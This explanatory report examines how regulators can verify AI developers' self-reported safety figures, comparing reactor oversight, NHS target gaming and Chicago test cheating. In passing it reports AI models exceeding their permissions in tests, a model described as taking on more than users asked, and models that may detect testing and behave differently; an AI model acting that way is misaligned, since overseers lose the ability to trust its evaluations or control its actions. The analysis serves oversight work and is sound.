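# Checking the safety figures that AI developers report about themselves

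## What developers report about safety and why regulators want to rely on it

Developers, the companies that train and release advanced AI models, test those models for dangerous abilities and publish some of the results. California and the European Union now require part of this reporting, and New York and Illinois will start to in 2027. Regulators of nuclear power, air pollution and cars have relied on companies' own figures for decades, and their experience gives a fair idea of when such figures can be trusted.

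In an invented but ordinary example, a developer reports that its new model gave usable answers to 2 percent of test requests for help with making a biological weapon, down from 9 percent for its previous model. A regulator with a small staff and several developers to watch might reasonably decide to spend its time on a different developer.

That decision is sound only if several conditions hold, and the regulator can't check any of them from the number 2 alone. Someone must have counted the answers correctly. The requests must have resembled what a determined person would type, including rephrasing and trying again. The tested model must have been the one that customers got, with the same safeguards, and it must have behaved the same way with customers as with testers. The developer must also have reported everything it found, including the runs with worse results.

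A safety indicator is a number or rating reported at intervals to show how safe a plant, product or AI system is. Regulators want indicators from the companies themselves because the companies know more. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that governments may entrench bad rules if they act early and leave the public exposed if they wait. The law responds by letting developers, who hold much of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, which public bodies verify. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

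The other reason is cost. Inspection is expensive, and a regulator that trusts its indicators can concentrate on the companies that look worst.

### How reactor regulators use reported figures

Graded oversight is regulation in which scrutiny rises or falls with measured performance. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run such a system, the Reactor Oversight Process, since 2000. It replaced periodic staff assessments that had a reputation for being inconsistent, subjective and opaque, according to the NRC staff's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026).

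Every quarter, each licensee (a company licensed to operate a reactor) sends the NRC a set of indicators. According to the NRC's *ROP Framework*, these include unplanned shutdowns, leakage of reactor coolant and performance in emergency drills. The NRC compares each indicator with fixed thresholds, the values at which its response changes, and gives it a colour of green, white, yellow or red. It also gives colours to its inspectors' findings, and uses both in a table called the Action Matrix, which sets out how it will respond. Inspectors check the licensees' figures as part of their rounds.

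The indicator for unplanned shutdowns, for example, is the number of such shutdowns per 7,000 hours that the reactor runs, which is about 80 percent of a year. The table below combines the thresholds in the NRC's *Performance Indicators* with the responses in the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program*, for a plant with no other problem on its record.

| Colour | Unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours | Safety margin | What follows |
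|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 3.0 or fewer | Normal | The baseline inspections that every plant receives |
| White | More than 3.0 | Slightly reduced | The licensee works out the cause, and the NRC inspects that work |
| Yellow | More than 6.0 | Much reduced but acceptable | The NRC also makes its own assessment of how far the problem extends |
| Red | More than 25.0 | Unacceptable loss | The NRC inspects broadly, including the plant's safety culture, and the licensee meets the Commissioners |

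A plant in a still worse category must shut down. Three white results in the same area used to count as much as one yellow, but in January 2026 the Commission approved ending this practice (NRC, *Staff Requirements*, 2026).

The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that the agency set the threshold between green and white so that about 95 percent of plants would be green based on their past record. Green therefore means something narrower than "safe". The agency based the higher thresholds on models of reactor risk where it could. An indicator moves from white to yellow at the value that would raise the estimated frequency of core damage by 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year, and from yellow to red at an increase of 1 in 10,000. Where the models gave no usable answer, the staff used existing legal limits or professional judgement, and some indicators have no yellow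 or red level.

Thresholds also give licensees a reason to care about single events. A reactor with three unplanned shutdowns in 7,000 hours scores exactly 3.0 and stays green. A fourth brings extra inspectors, so the licensee has money at stake in whether that shutdown counts as "unplanned."

The NRC's task group tried to choose indicators that met six criteria:

1. People can measure the indicator objectively.
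2. It allows a threshold, informed by risk, that can guide what the NRC and the licensee do.
3. It gives a reasonable sample of performance in the area it covers.
4. It is a valid and verifiable indication of that performance.
5. It encourages the licensee and the NRC to act appropriately.
6. It leaves them time to correct a problem before the public faces undue risk.

The invented 2 percent could be measured fairly objectively once everyone had agreed on the requests and the scoring. A threshold for it would be hard to justify, because no accepted model converts a rate of dangerous answers into expected deaths, whereas engineers can estimate how extra reactor shutdowns affect the chance of core damage. Whether anyone could verify the figure depends on what records the developer keeps and whom it gives access.

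Even good indicators miss some problems. When the NRC tried out its first set on 17 plants that it had already rated by other means, the indicators generally distinguished the poor plants from the superior ones but worked less well for those in the middle. Some of the poor plants had faults, such as design faults, for which no valid indicator existed, and the agency left those to its inspectors.

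The NRC nevertheless relies heavily on the figures. In its annual assessments for 2025, the NRC (2026) put 90 of 95 reactors in the best category, five in the next and none lower. The average yearly number of indicators worse than green was 86 percent lower in 2015–2024 than in 2000–2014, and the staff cited this decline when they proposed to inspect less. The Commission agreed in March 2026. Together with related changes, its decision cuts baseline inspection hours by 38 percent, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*.

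On its own, a fall in self-reported problems could mean that plants had become safer or that operators had become better at making their reports look good. But the staff also had evidence that emergency shutdowns, which are hard to hide, had roughly halved, and that events the agency classes as possible precursors of an accident had fallen by about 60 percent, so most of the improvement is probably real. Accuracy still matters for more than one plant's colour rating, because good figures can lead regulators to loosen oversight of a whole industry.

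### What AI developers report, and to whom

The AI laws described below require documents. None of them yet sets a numerical safety indicator with thresholds that raise or lower scrutiny, and Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that California law sets no substantive standard that a model must meet before release.

The system card, which a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities and the tests it went through, is the document most likely to contain a figure like the 2 percent. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted on 29 September 2025 according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, requires developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, to publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on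 Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's guide, says that a system card can serve as this report. Large developers must also include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the part outsiders played.

According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill defines a "catastrophic" risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. Reporting figures on many other harms therefore remains voluntary. Even for weapons, the developer reports on the assessments that its own framework calls for, so the state receives results from tests it did not choose.

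In that framework, a large developer explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), the developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish and explain any material change within 30 days. The framework contains more about methods and commitments than figures, but a checker can compare the developer's reported figures against it.

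Developers also report to the state in confidence. They send the California Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and they must report critical safety incidents there within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat (Brookings, *What is California's AI safety law*). Incident reports could in principle show whether a reassuring system card was right. But outsiders cannot get them through public records requests, CalMatters (2025) reported, and the office will not publish its first report on the incidents until 2027. The reporting duty also has gaps. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, September 2026) reported that an incident known as the OpenAI hack fell outside the law.

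New York has copied much of this. Governor Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025 and its final amendments on 27 March 2026, and the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the law's requirements for frameworks and transparency reports are identical to California's. The deadline for reporting incidents is shorter, at 72 hours (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law and can write further rules.

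Illinois went further in July 2026, becoming the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirements for audits and published frameworks take effect in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). California may follow. In September 2026 Governor Newsom told state agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory independent verification. The federal government has opposed state laws of this kind (CSIS, *Toward a Federal Framework*), so the state requirements could still be scaled back.

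In the European Union, developers report mainly to a regulator. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most advanced models to notify the European Commission of those models and to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, broadly those large enough to affect society as a whole. The Commission states that most of the relevant companies have signed a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to comply. According to the Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), signatories write a Safety and Security Framework, which must describe, among other things, who in the company is responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking each risk.

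The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to a model to test it, and require corrective measures (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

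As of early December 2026, the duties that California and the EU impose on developers are in force, while those of New York and Illinois have not yet taken effect. Of the authorities now operating, the EU's AI Office has the clearest power to check a developer's figure by running its own test.

### Four ways a figure can mislead

Suppose the true figure is worse than the 2 percent the developer reported. The developer could have arrived at its figure in four ways, and a check that catches one of them can miss the others.

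The simplest cause of a wrong figure is honest error. A scoring program marks some dangerous answers as refusals, or an engineer tests last month's version of the model by mistake. Such errors can as easily make the model look worse as better. Anyone who checks the stored answers and the test logs has a good chance of finding them.

It is harder to prove that a developer chose methods that favour its model, because each choice may be defensible. The developer chooses the prompts, the tools the model can use, the number of attempts and the scoring rules. If a request has a 2 percent chance of success on each independent attempt, someone who tries ten times succeeds about 18 percent of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Both figures are correct, so a developer can publish the smaller one without lying, and an auditor who checks the logs will find that they match it. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU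 AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that decisions about what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing shape a model's safety profile, and that no rule requires providers to disclose them as decisions.

The model may also refuse 98 percent of the test requests, and do so again if the regulator runs the same test, but refuse a smaller share in ordinary use. The developer may have trained it on the test questions or close copies of them, or the model may detect cues that it is being tested and respond differently. Either can happen without anyone at the company intending it. To find the difference, the checker needs different questions or evidence from real use, because better records of the test won't reveal it.

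Falsification means reporting a figure that the reporter knows to be untrue. For example, a developer might report 2 percent in its system card when its logs show 6 percent. Outsiders can find this hard to tell apart from an honest error, because the records contradict the report in both cases and the difference is whether someone knew the figure was wrong. That difference matters in law. The law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and violations can lead to fines.

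Gaming means improving the reported figure without improving the safety it is meant to measure, and it can fall into more than one of these categories. It includes choosing a method because it gives a flattering result and training a model to pass one particular test. It doesn't always break a rule. The boundaries between categories are sometimes unclear. For example, a developer that runs a test five times and publishes the best run has made a favourable choice of method, but if it also says it ran the test only once, it has falsified the report.

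## What AI developers control in producing a safety figure

A developer makes a series of choices between training a model and publishing a figure about it, and several of them can change the figure greatly without anyone recording a false number.

The best public evidence comes from tests of ability, because outsiders run some of those tests themselves and can compare results. Safety tests work in much the same way, but the developer often has the opposite incentive. It wants a high score on a puzzle test, but a high score on a test of whether the model can help build a weapon brings scrutiny, while a low one reassures people. A regulator should therefore watch for choices that keep the model from performing as well as it can.

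### Training data

A developer chooses what its model learns from, so it can prepare the model for a particular test. Chatbot Arena, also called LMArena, is a public website where visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to rate each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) varied the share of Arena data in a model's training while keeping the total amount of training fixed. On a related test called ArenaHard, the model's win rate rose from 23.5 percent with no Arena data to 49.9 percent when Arena data made up 70 percent of the mix. The gain on other tasks was small, so the model had mostly become better at Arena-style questions.

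Developers that serve their own models in the Arena collect this data because they see every request visitors send to those models. When the researchers entered three variants instead of one, their share of the Arena's requests rose from 5.9 to 19.4 percent. They did not show that any large developer had trained on such data to raise its rating. Eight of the 13 authors also worked for Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena, and the paper discloses this interest.

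For a safety test, the equivalent is training a model to refuse requests that resemble the test questions. Developers ought to train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so this isn't suspicious in itself, but it is one more reason for a regulator to use questions the developer hasn't seen.

### The version tested

A developer produces many versions of a model and may give closely related ones the same name. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. The launch text, reproduced in Willison's *Llama 4*, advertised an Arena rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", which was different from the version people could download.

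LMArena objected within days, writing that Meta should have made it clearer that the model it entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The site also released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons, which contained long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena then rated the version that people could download. That version ranked below models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, most of which had been available for some time. A user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put it in 32nd place.

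In Meta's favour, 1417 was the real rating of the model it entered, and that model had "Experimental" in its name. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the Arena did not specifically forbid customized versions, but also that Meta did not say the result didn't apply to the freely available model. Meta told the press that it experiments with all kinds of versions.

Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports. LeCun had played almost no part in Meta's language models since the first Llama and was leaving after open disagreements, so his account is weaker evidence than a confession from someone on the team. Even so,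 Llama 4 is the closest case here to documented misreporting. The evidence supports the charge that Meta presented a real score misleadingly, but doesn't show that Meta invented one.

When choosing which version of a model to test, a developer also decides whether to leave on the safeguards that customers usually get, such as filters and monitoring. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI disclosed that it measured the highest cybersecurity scores of GPT-6 Astra, a model it launched in September 2026, without those safeguards. A regulator may well want both a score without safeguards, which estimates what someone who got past them could do, and a score with them, which estimates what an ordinary customer could do.

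Comparing a model tested with safeguards to one tested without them can be misleading. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what it has permission to do. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, "without production safeguards", did so 48 percent of the time, and Astra did so 0 percent of the time. The sentence reporting these results doesn't specify whether Astra had safeguards. If Astra also ran without them, the drop is a large improvement in the model. If Astra ran with them, the safeguards may account for some of the drop, and Sol with its own safeguards might have exceeded its permissions much less than 48 percent of the time.

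### The test setup

The test setup includes the prompts, tools, number of attempts and scoring rules, as well as the harness, which is the software that passes information between the model and the test. The clearest public measurement of the setup's effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports both scores and a larger gap for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 97.5 percent with an adapted setup and 49.8 percent with the standard one.

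The difference comes mostly from how much the model can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what its engineers found when they investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores. After every move, the standard software deleted the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and some brief notes. Once that record passed 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest part of it. OpenAI turned on one setting that keeps the reasoning and another that summarises old material instead of deleting it, and Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

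OpenAI prefers these settings because its customers get them in ChatGPT and in its coding product, Codex. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, has every company's model use the same minimal interface in its standard setup so that the scores can be compared. Both reasons are good. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels. Its results for GPT-6 Astra, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also cover another choice, how much reasoning the tester asks the model to do.

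| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

These twelve scores are all correct, and they range from 17.5 to 99.9 percent for one model on one set of games. OpenAI's announcement featured the 99.9 percent score. Changing the reasoning effort moves the score by up to 45 points in the standard setup but by about 3 in the adapted one, so correcting for an unusual setup requires rerunning the test rather than adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

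The setup also limits comparisons over time. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8 percent with the standard software. Comparing that with Astra's 99.9 percent would overstate the new model's improvement, because part of the gain came from the new settings. The fairer comparison is with the 62.7 percent that Astra scored with the standard software.

OpenAI looked for better settings because a low score puzzled it and made its model look bad. On a test of hacking or weapons knowledge, a low score makes the model look safe, so a developer has much less reason to ask whether the test software is limiting the model. If a developer ran such a test with software that discards the model's reasoning, it could publish a reassuring figure while its customers used a more capable setup. OpenAI recommends that people who compare models use the settings that best match real use. Following that advice in tests of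 dangerous abilities would often make a developer's figures look worse, which is a good reason for a regulator to adopt it.

### The number of attempts and runs

SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, and Astra's score depends on how many attempts it gets. According to noze, Astra solved 88.0 percent of the tasks on its first attempt and 99.2 percent within four. The older Sol solved 55.9 percent on its first attempt and 68.7 percent within four.

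These results also show that the first-attempt rate is not enough to calculate the effect of repeated attempts. If Sol had the same 55.9 percent chance on every task and every try, it would have solved about 96 percent of tasks within four attempts (1 − 0.441⁴). It solved 68.7 percent, because a model that fails a task once tends to fail it again. The same problem applies to the hypothetical 2 percent rate of dangerous answers. If those answers all come from a few badly guarded requests, an attacker gains little by repeating the other requests but might gain a lot more by rewording them. A regulator that cares about persistent users needs the developer to run repeated attempts and report the results.

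The total number of runs matters most when a figure is very low. If a model misbehaves in none of 100 independent runs, its developer could publish "0 percent", but a model with a true rate of 3 percent would still produce that result about one time in twenty. The developer could publish the same figure after 1,000 runs without misbehavior, when the corresponding true rate is about 0.3 percent.

### Choosing which result to publish

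Developers usually have more results than they publish, and choosing among them creates a bias even when every result is genuine. The Arena let some companies test several model variants in private and publish only the one they preferred. Singh and colleagues counted the private variants tested from January to March 2025 and found 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Including the Arena's separate leaderboard for models that handle images brought Meta's total to 43. They found none from academic laboratories, and suspected that only some entrants knew that private testing was possible.

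Suppose that the 27 variants were all equally good. Their measured scores would still differ, because each score depends on which visitors happened to vote and what they asked. If *s* is the standard deviation of that random variation and μ is the true score that all the variants share, the expected value of the best measured score is

E[best of *n*] ≈ μ + *c*(*n*) × *s*

where *c*(*n*) depends only on the number of variants when the variation follows a normal distribution. It is about 0.56 for two variants, 1.5 for ten and 2.0 for 27. A company that publishes the best of 27 can thus expect to report a score about two standard deviations too high, although no variant is better than any other. The gain grows slowly after that, reaching only about 2.5 for a hundred variants.

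The researchers tried this on the real Arena by entering the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other companies' models or versions ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way, so a 17-point gap is about what chance would produce. If those margins are the usual 95 percent intervals, *s* is a little over 10 points, and the best of 27 identical entries would score about 20 points too high on average. Two versions that did differ scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

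Real variants differ, so part of the gain from choosing among them comes from finding a better model. The rest is luck, and it tends to vanish when someone tests the chosen model again. Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of the private variants they counted, so they showed that Meta could have picked the best of 27, but not that it did so or how much its rating gained. They accept that private testing has legitimate uses, and recommend that the Arena publish every score and limit the number of variants a company can test at once.

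In a safety test, the developer would choose the lowest result. Suppose a model gives usable answers to 4 percent of dangerous requests. If the developer tests 27 equally safe variants on 500 requests each and publishes the lowest result, it should expect to report about 2.4 percent. With 5,000 requests, results vary less by chance, and the expected figure is about 3.5 percent. A regulator can estimate this bias if it knows how many variants the developer tested and how many requests it used, but not if the system card gives only the final percentage.

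Companies also choose which tests to feature. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review of the GPT-6.2 launch, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that OpenAI's graphs are "as always somewhat selected" to look favourable, though readers can click through to the others. The review also includes two very different assessments of how well GPT-6.2 Astra does what people want. The research firm SemiAnalysis gave it 37.6 percent for "alignment" on one benchmark, against 9.3 percent for the previous best model, largely because it asked for permission and protected personal data in healthcare and insurance tasks. Mowshowitz calls it "pretty misaligned", drawing on users' reports that it takes on more than they asked for. Both can be right because they use the same word for different behaviour, so a developer that had to report one alignment figure would have a lot of freedom in choosing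 it.

### When to test and when to stop

A developer also decides when it has tested enough. It might have a policy of releasing a model once a test shows 3 percent or fewer dangerous answers. If the true rate is 4 percent and the test again has 500 requests, each run has about a 15 percent chance of passing. If the developer makes a trivial change after each failure and tries again, it has about an 80 percent chance of passing within ten runs. Everyone involved could believe that the last change had fixed the problem.

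People also tend to look harder for mistakes in results they dislike. OpenAI investigated its ARC-AGI-3 score, found a real limitation in how the standard setup treated its model, and published the details. But a company that investigates only disappointing results will correct only the errors that make its results look worse. A regulator can ask for the dates of all runs, the changes made between them, and the rule the company set in advance for when to stop.

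A published figure that was accurate at launch can also become outdated once customers are no longer using the version that was tested. California's rule on substantially modified models leaves the developer to judge whether a series of small updates calls for a new report.

### Pressure from competitors and reasons to be accurate

Testing takes time, and a rival's launch adds pressure to finish sooner. The best-documented effect of this pressure is on what developers are willing to promise. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework first issued in 2023, set out levels of AI ability and the protections each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic (2026) dropped that commitment in version 3.0, released on 24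 February.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that the company dropped its commitment to pause because it "didn't really feel, with the rapid advance of AI," that unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). In the policy, Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* adds that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that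 no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

The argument is serious, but any developer could use it to justify relaxing almost any safeguard, and each company that does so gives the next a stronger case for doing the same. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, and sections on risk reports and external review. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the change as replacing hard barriers to release with arguments that the company itself finds reasonable, but credits Anthropic for dropping the commitment openly instead of quietly breaking it later.

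None of this is evidence that Anthropic changed a test result, and the new policy could make its figures either more or less reliable. A rule that stops development at a certain level of ability gives staff a reason to hope that the model scores just below that level, much as a reactor operator has a reason to hope that a fourth shutdown won't count. Removing the rule weakens that temptation, but it also leaves outsiders without a fixed threshold to compare the result against.

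Developers also have reasons to report accurately. Misleading figures can hurt them once people notice. According to LeCun, Mark Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" in the Llama 4 results and sidelined Meta's whole generative AI organisation. Customers who choose a model for its scores can switch to another if it does poorly on their own work. Competitors have a motive to expose one another, as Cohere's part in the Arena study illustrates. And a developer will report to the same regulators on one model after another, so a figure that turns out to be false can make them doubt all its later ones.

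Companies do sometimes publish figures that attract more scrutiny. According to noze, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had reached the top level of OpenAI's own risk scale for cybersecurity. The company deserves some credit for this, but it can also sell the model's skill at cybersecurity, so the disclosure was less damaging than admitting that the model often ignored its instructions would have been.

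These incentives work best where outsiders can discover the truth quickly. Anyone could download Llama 4 and compare it with its advertised rating, and the difference came out within days. Customers have no similar way to notice that a model helps with a biological weapon in 6 percent of attempts instead of 2, because hardly any of them will ever ask, and most of the people such a weapon would harm aren't customers.

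## Kinds of gaming known from public-service targets

When customers can't tell that a safety figure is misleading, a regulator has to look for signs of gaming in the figure and the records behind it. Much of what researchers know about those signs comes from English hospitals and Chicago schools, where officials attached serious consequences to a few numbers and kept detailed data on individual patients and pupils.

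*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examines the targets that the British government set for the National Health Service (NHS) in England. From 2001 the government published an annual star rating for each NHS trust, an organisation that runs services such as hospitals or ambulances. Each rating combined about 50 kinds of targets. Managers risked losing their jobs if their trust did badly, while trusts that did well could earn more autonomy. Similarly, a reactor with green indicators receives only baseline inspections. The trusts supplied much of the data themselves.

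Two well-known laws predict trouble in such a system. Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart formulated in the mid-1970s about targets for the money supply, holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. Hood and Piotrowska, in *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's shorter version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more an indicator counts in decisions, the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor.

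Both laws give a regulator reason to expect gaming but don't describe what to look for. Bevan and Hood's types of gaming are more useful for that, because each type leaves different traces.

### Three types of gaming, and two close relatives

A ratchet effect can arise when an authority bases next year's target on this year's performance. Managers who expect to keep their jobs then have a reason to hold back so that the next target is easier. Bevan and Hood repeat an old observation that a wise Soviet factory director would fulfil the plan by 105 percent but never by 125. They also cite research that found ratchet effects in NHS cost targets in the 1990s. A manager can also get an easier target by arguing for one at the start, and European carmakers had a similar reason to inflate the baseline for their later emission targets.

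A target can create a threshold effect, in which organisations below it try harder, as intended, but those well above it let their performance slip. English ambulance trusts had to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and they tended to achieve this without far exceeding it. Critics alleged that some trusts met the target by moving depots from the countryside into towns, which would have left people in rural areas waiting longer.

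Output distortion means meeting the target at the expense of something that doesn't count towards it. One large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years, and probably more.

Bevan and Hood also discuss altered records under the heading of output distortion. A checker should treat altered records separately from other output distortion because the two call for different evidence. The hospital's appointment figures, for example, could be accurate even while its existing patients went blind.

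Creative categorization, as Hood and Piotrowska call it, falls between neglect and altered records. It means putting a case in whichever category makes the figure look better. The NHS had a target for moving emergency patients from trolleys into beds within 12 hours, and one response was to put the trolleys in hallways and count them as beds. Hood and Piotrowska compare creative categorization to tax avoidance, and making up a number to tax evasion.

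### Ambulance times and emergency waits

Ambulance response times show most clearly what altered records look like. Traffic and distance give no reason for a sudden change at eight minutes, so the number of responses should fall gradually from one minute to the next. The Commission for Health Improvement, an NHS inspectorate, found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" times to bring them under the eight-minute target. Bevan and Hood reproduce a chart in which the number of responses jumps at eight minutes, which strongly implies that someone had changed times between eight and nine minutes to less than eight.

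Trusts also had room to interpret the rules. Some classed fewer than 10 percent of their emergency calls as life-threatening and others more than 50 percent, and it was unclear when the clock should start. So two trusts that both reported 75 percent could have been measuring different things.

Bevan and Hood could compare the official figures for hospital emergency departments with inspectors' surveys of patients. The target was for patients to spend less than four hours in the department. Officially, 96 percent of visits met it in 2004/05, but only 77 percent of surveyed patients reported a visit that short. Patients may misremember, or start counting earlier than the hospital does, so the 19-point gap doesn't measure gaming alone. The survey figure had also risen from 69 percent two years earlier, so some of the reported improvement was probably real.

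Surveys of doctors and inspectors' reports describe some of the methods hospitals have used to game targets. Hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the period when the government measured their performance. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of letting them in, which could delay ambulances that other people needed.

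Deliberate false reporting seems to have been less common than error. In 2002 the Audit Commission, a public spending watchdog, spot-checked waiting-list data at 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. These are the best figures available, but they are weak because nobody audited the data systematically. Across the studies that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7 and 33 percent of organisations appeared to be gaming.

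### Who games a target

How much people game targets depends on their motives as well as their opportunities. Bevan and Hood's four types of actor include "saints", who volunteer their failures, as a London hospital did when it suspended its heart and lung transplants after two runs of bad results. "Honest triers" don't advertise their failures but don't manipulate the data. "Reactive gamers" broadly share the government's goals but will game a target if they have a reason and a chance. For example, a target for family doctors to see patients within 48 hours led many areas to stop taking bookings more than 48 hours ahead.

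"Rational maniacs", the last type, don't share the goals at all and manipulate data to hide what they are doing. Bevan and Hood's example is Harold Shipman, a family doctor who killed at least 215 patients and seemed able to stop when he had reason to think he was under suspicion. They argue that Shipman could have kept his patients' deaths below any published threshold for a statistical alarm, which is one reason they favour some randomness in monitoring.

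When everyone has met a target, a regulator can't tell from the result which managers were honest and which gamed it. The number of gamers can also grow, because honest managers who see gamers rewarded learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage, and some of them will start gaming too. An AI developer faces a similar problem whenever it publishes an unflattering result that its competitors would have withheld.

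### Cheating in Chicago classrooms

Detailed data can expose cheating even when people try to hide it. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for teachers and school administrators who had cheated on behalf of their pupils, for example by changing answer sheets. They had every answer that Chicago pupils in grades 3 to 8 gave on a standard test between 1993 and 2000.

They combined two signs. The first was a jump in scores that didn't last, because a pupil whose teacher has corrected the answers hasn't learned anything. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class by its average gain and calculated

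score = *r*(this year)² + (1 − *r*(next year))²

where *r* is the class's rank among all classes, from 0 for the smallest gain to 1 for the largest. A class with an excellent teacher might rank at 0.95 this year and its pupils at 0.50 the next, which gives about 1.15. If the pupils instead fall to 0.05 the next year, the score is about 1.8.

The second sign was odd patterns in the answers, such as many pupils giving the same answers to a run of hard questions, or getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Either sign can have an innocent explanation, but the two were almost unrelated in ordinary classrooms and strongly related where cheating was likely, so both together were much stronger evidence of cheating than either alone.

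Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating happened in at least 4 to 5 percent of classrooms each year. The true rate is probably higher, since their method would miss a teacher who only allowed extra time. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt 2002) describes a check of the method, in which the school system retested more than 100 classrooms under controlled conditions in spring 2002. Scores fell sharply in the classrooms they had suspected of cheating, while the other classrooms kept their gains.

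Cheating also rose with the incentive to cheat. After Chicago raised the stakes of the test in 1996, mainly for low-achieving pupils, cheating rose sharply in low-achieving classrooms but not in the others. A regulator with limited time should therefore look hardest at companies close to a threshold.

However, an earlier analysis by the same researchers estimated that cheating occurred in about 2 percent of classrooms and accounted for no more than 10 percent of the rise in the city's scores, according to The Chicago Reporter.

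### Real gains from a target that people gamed

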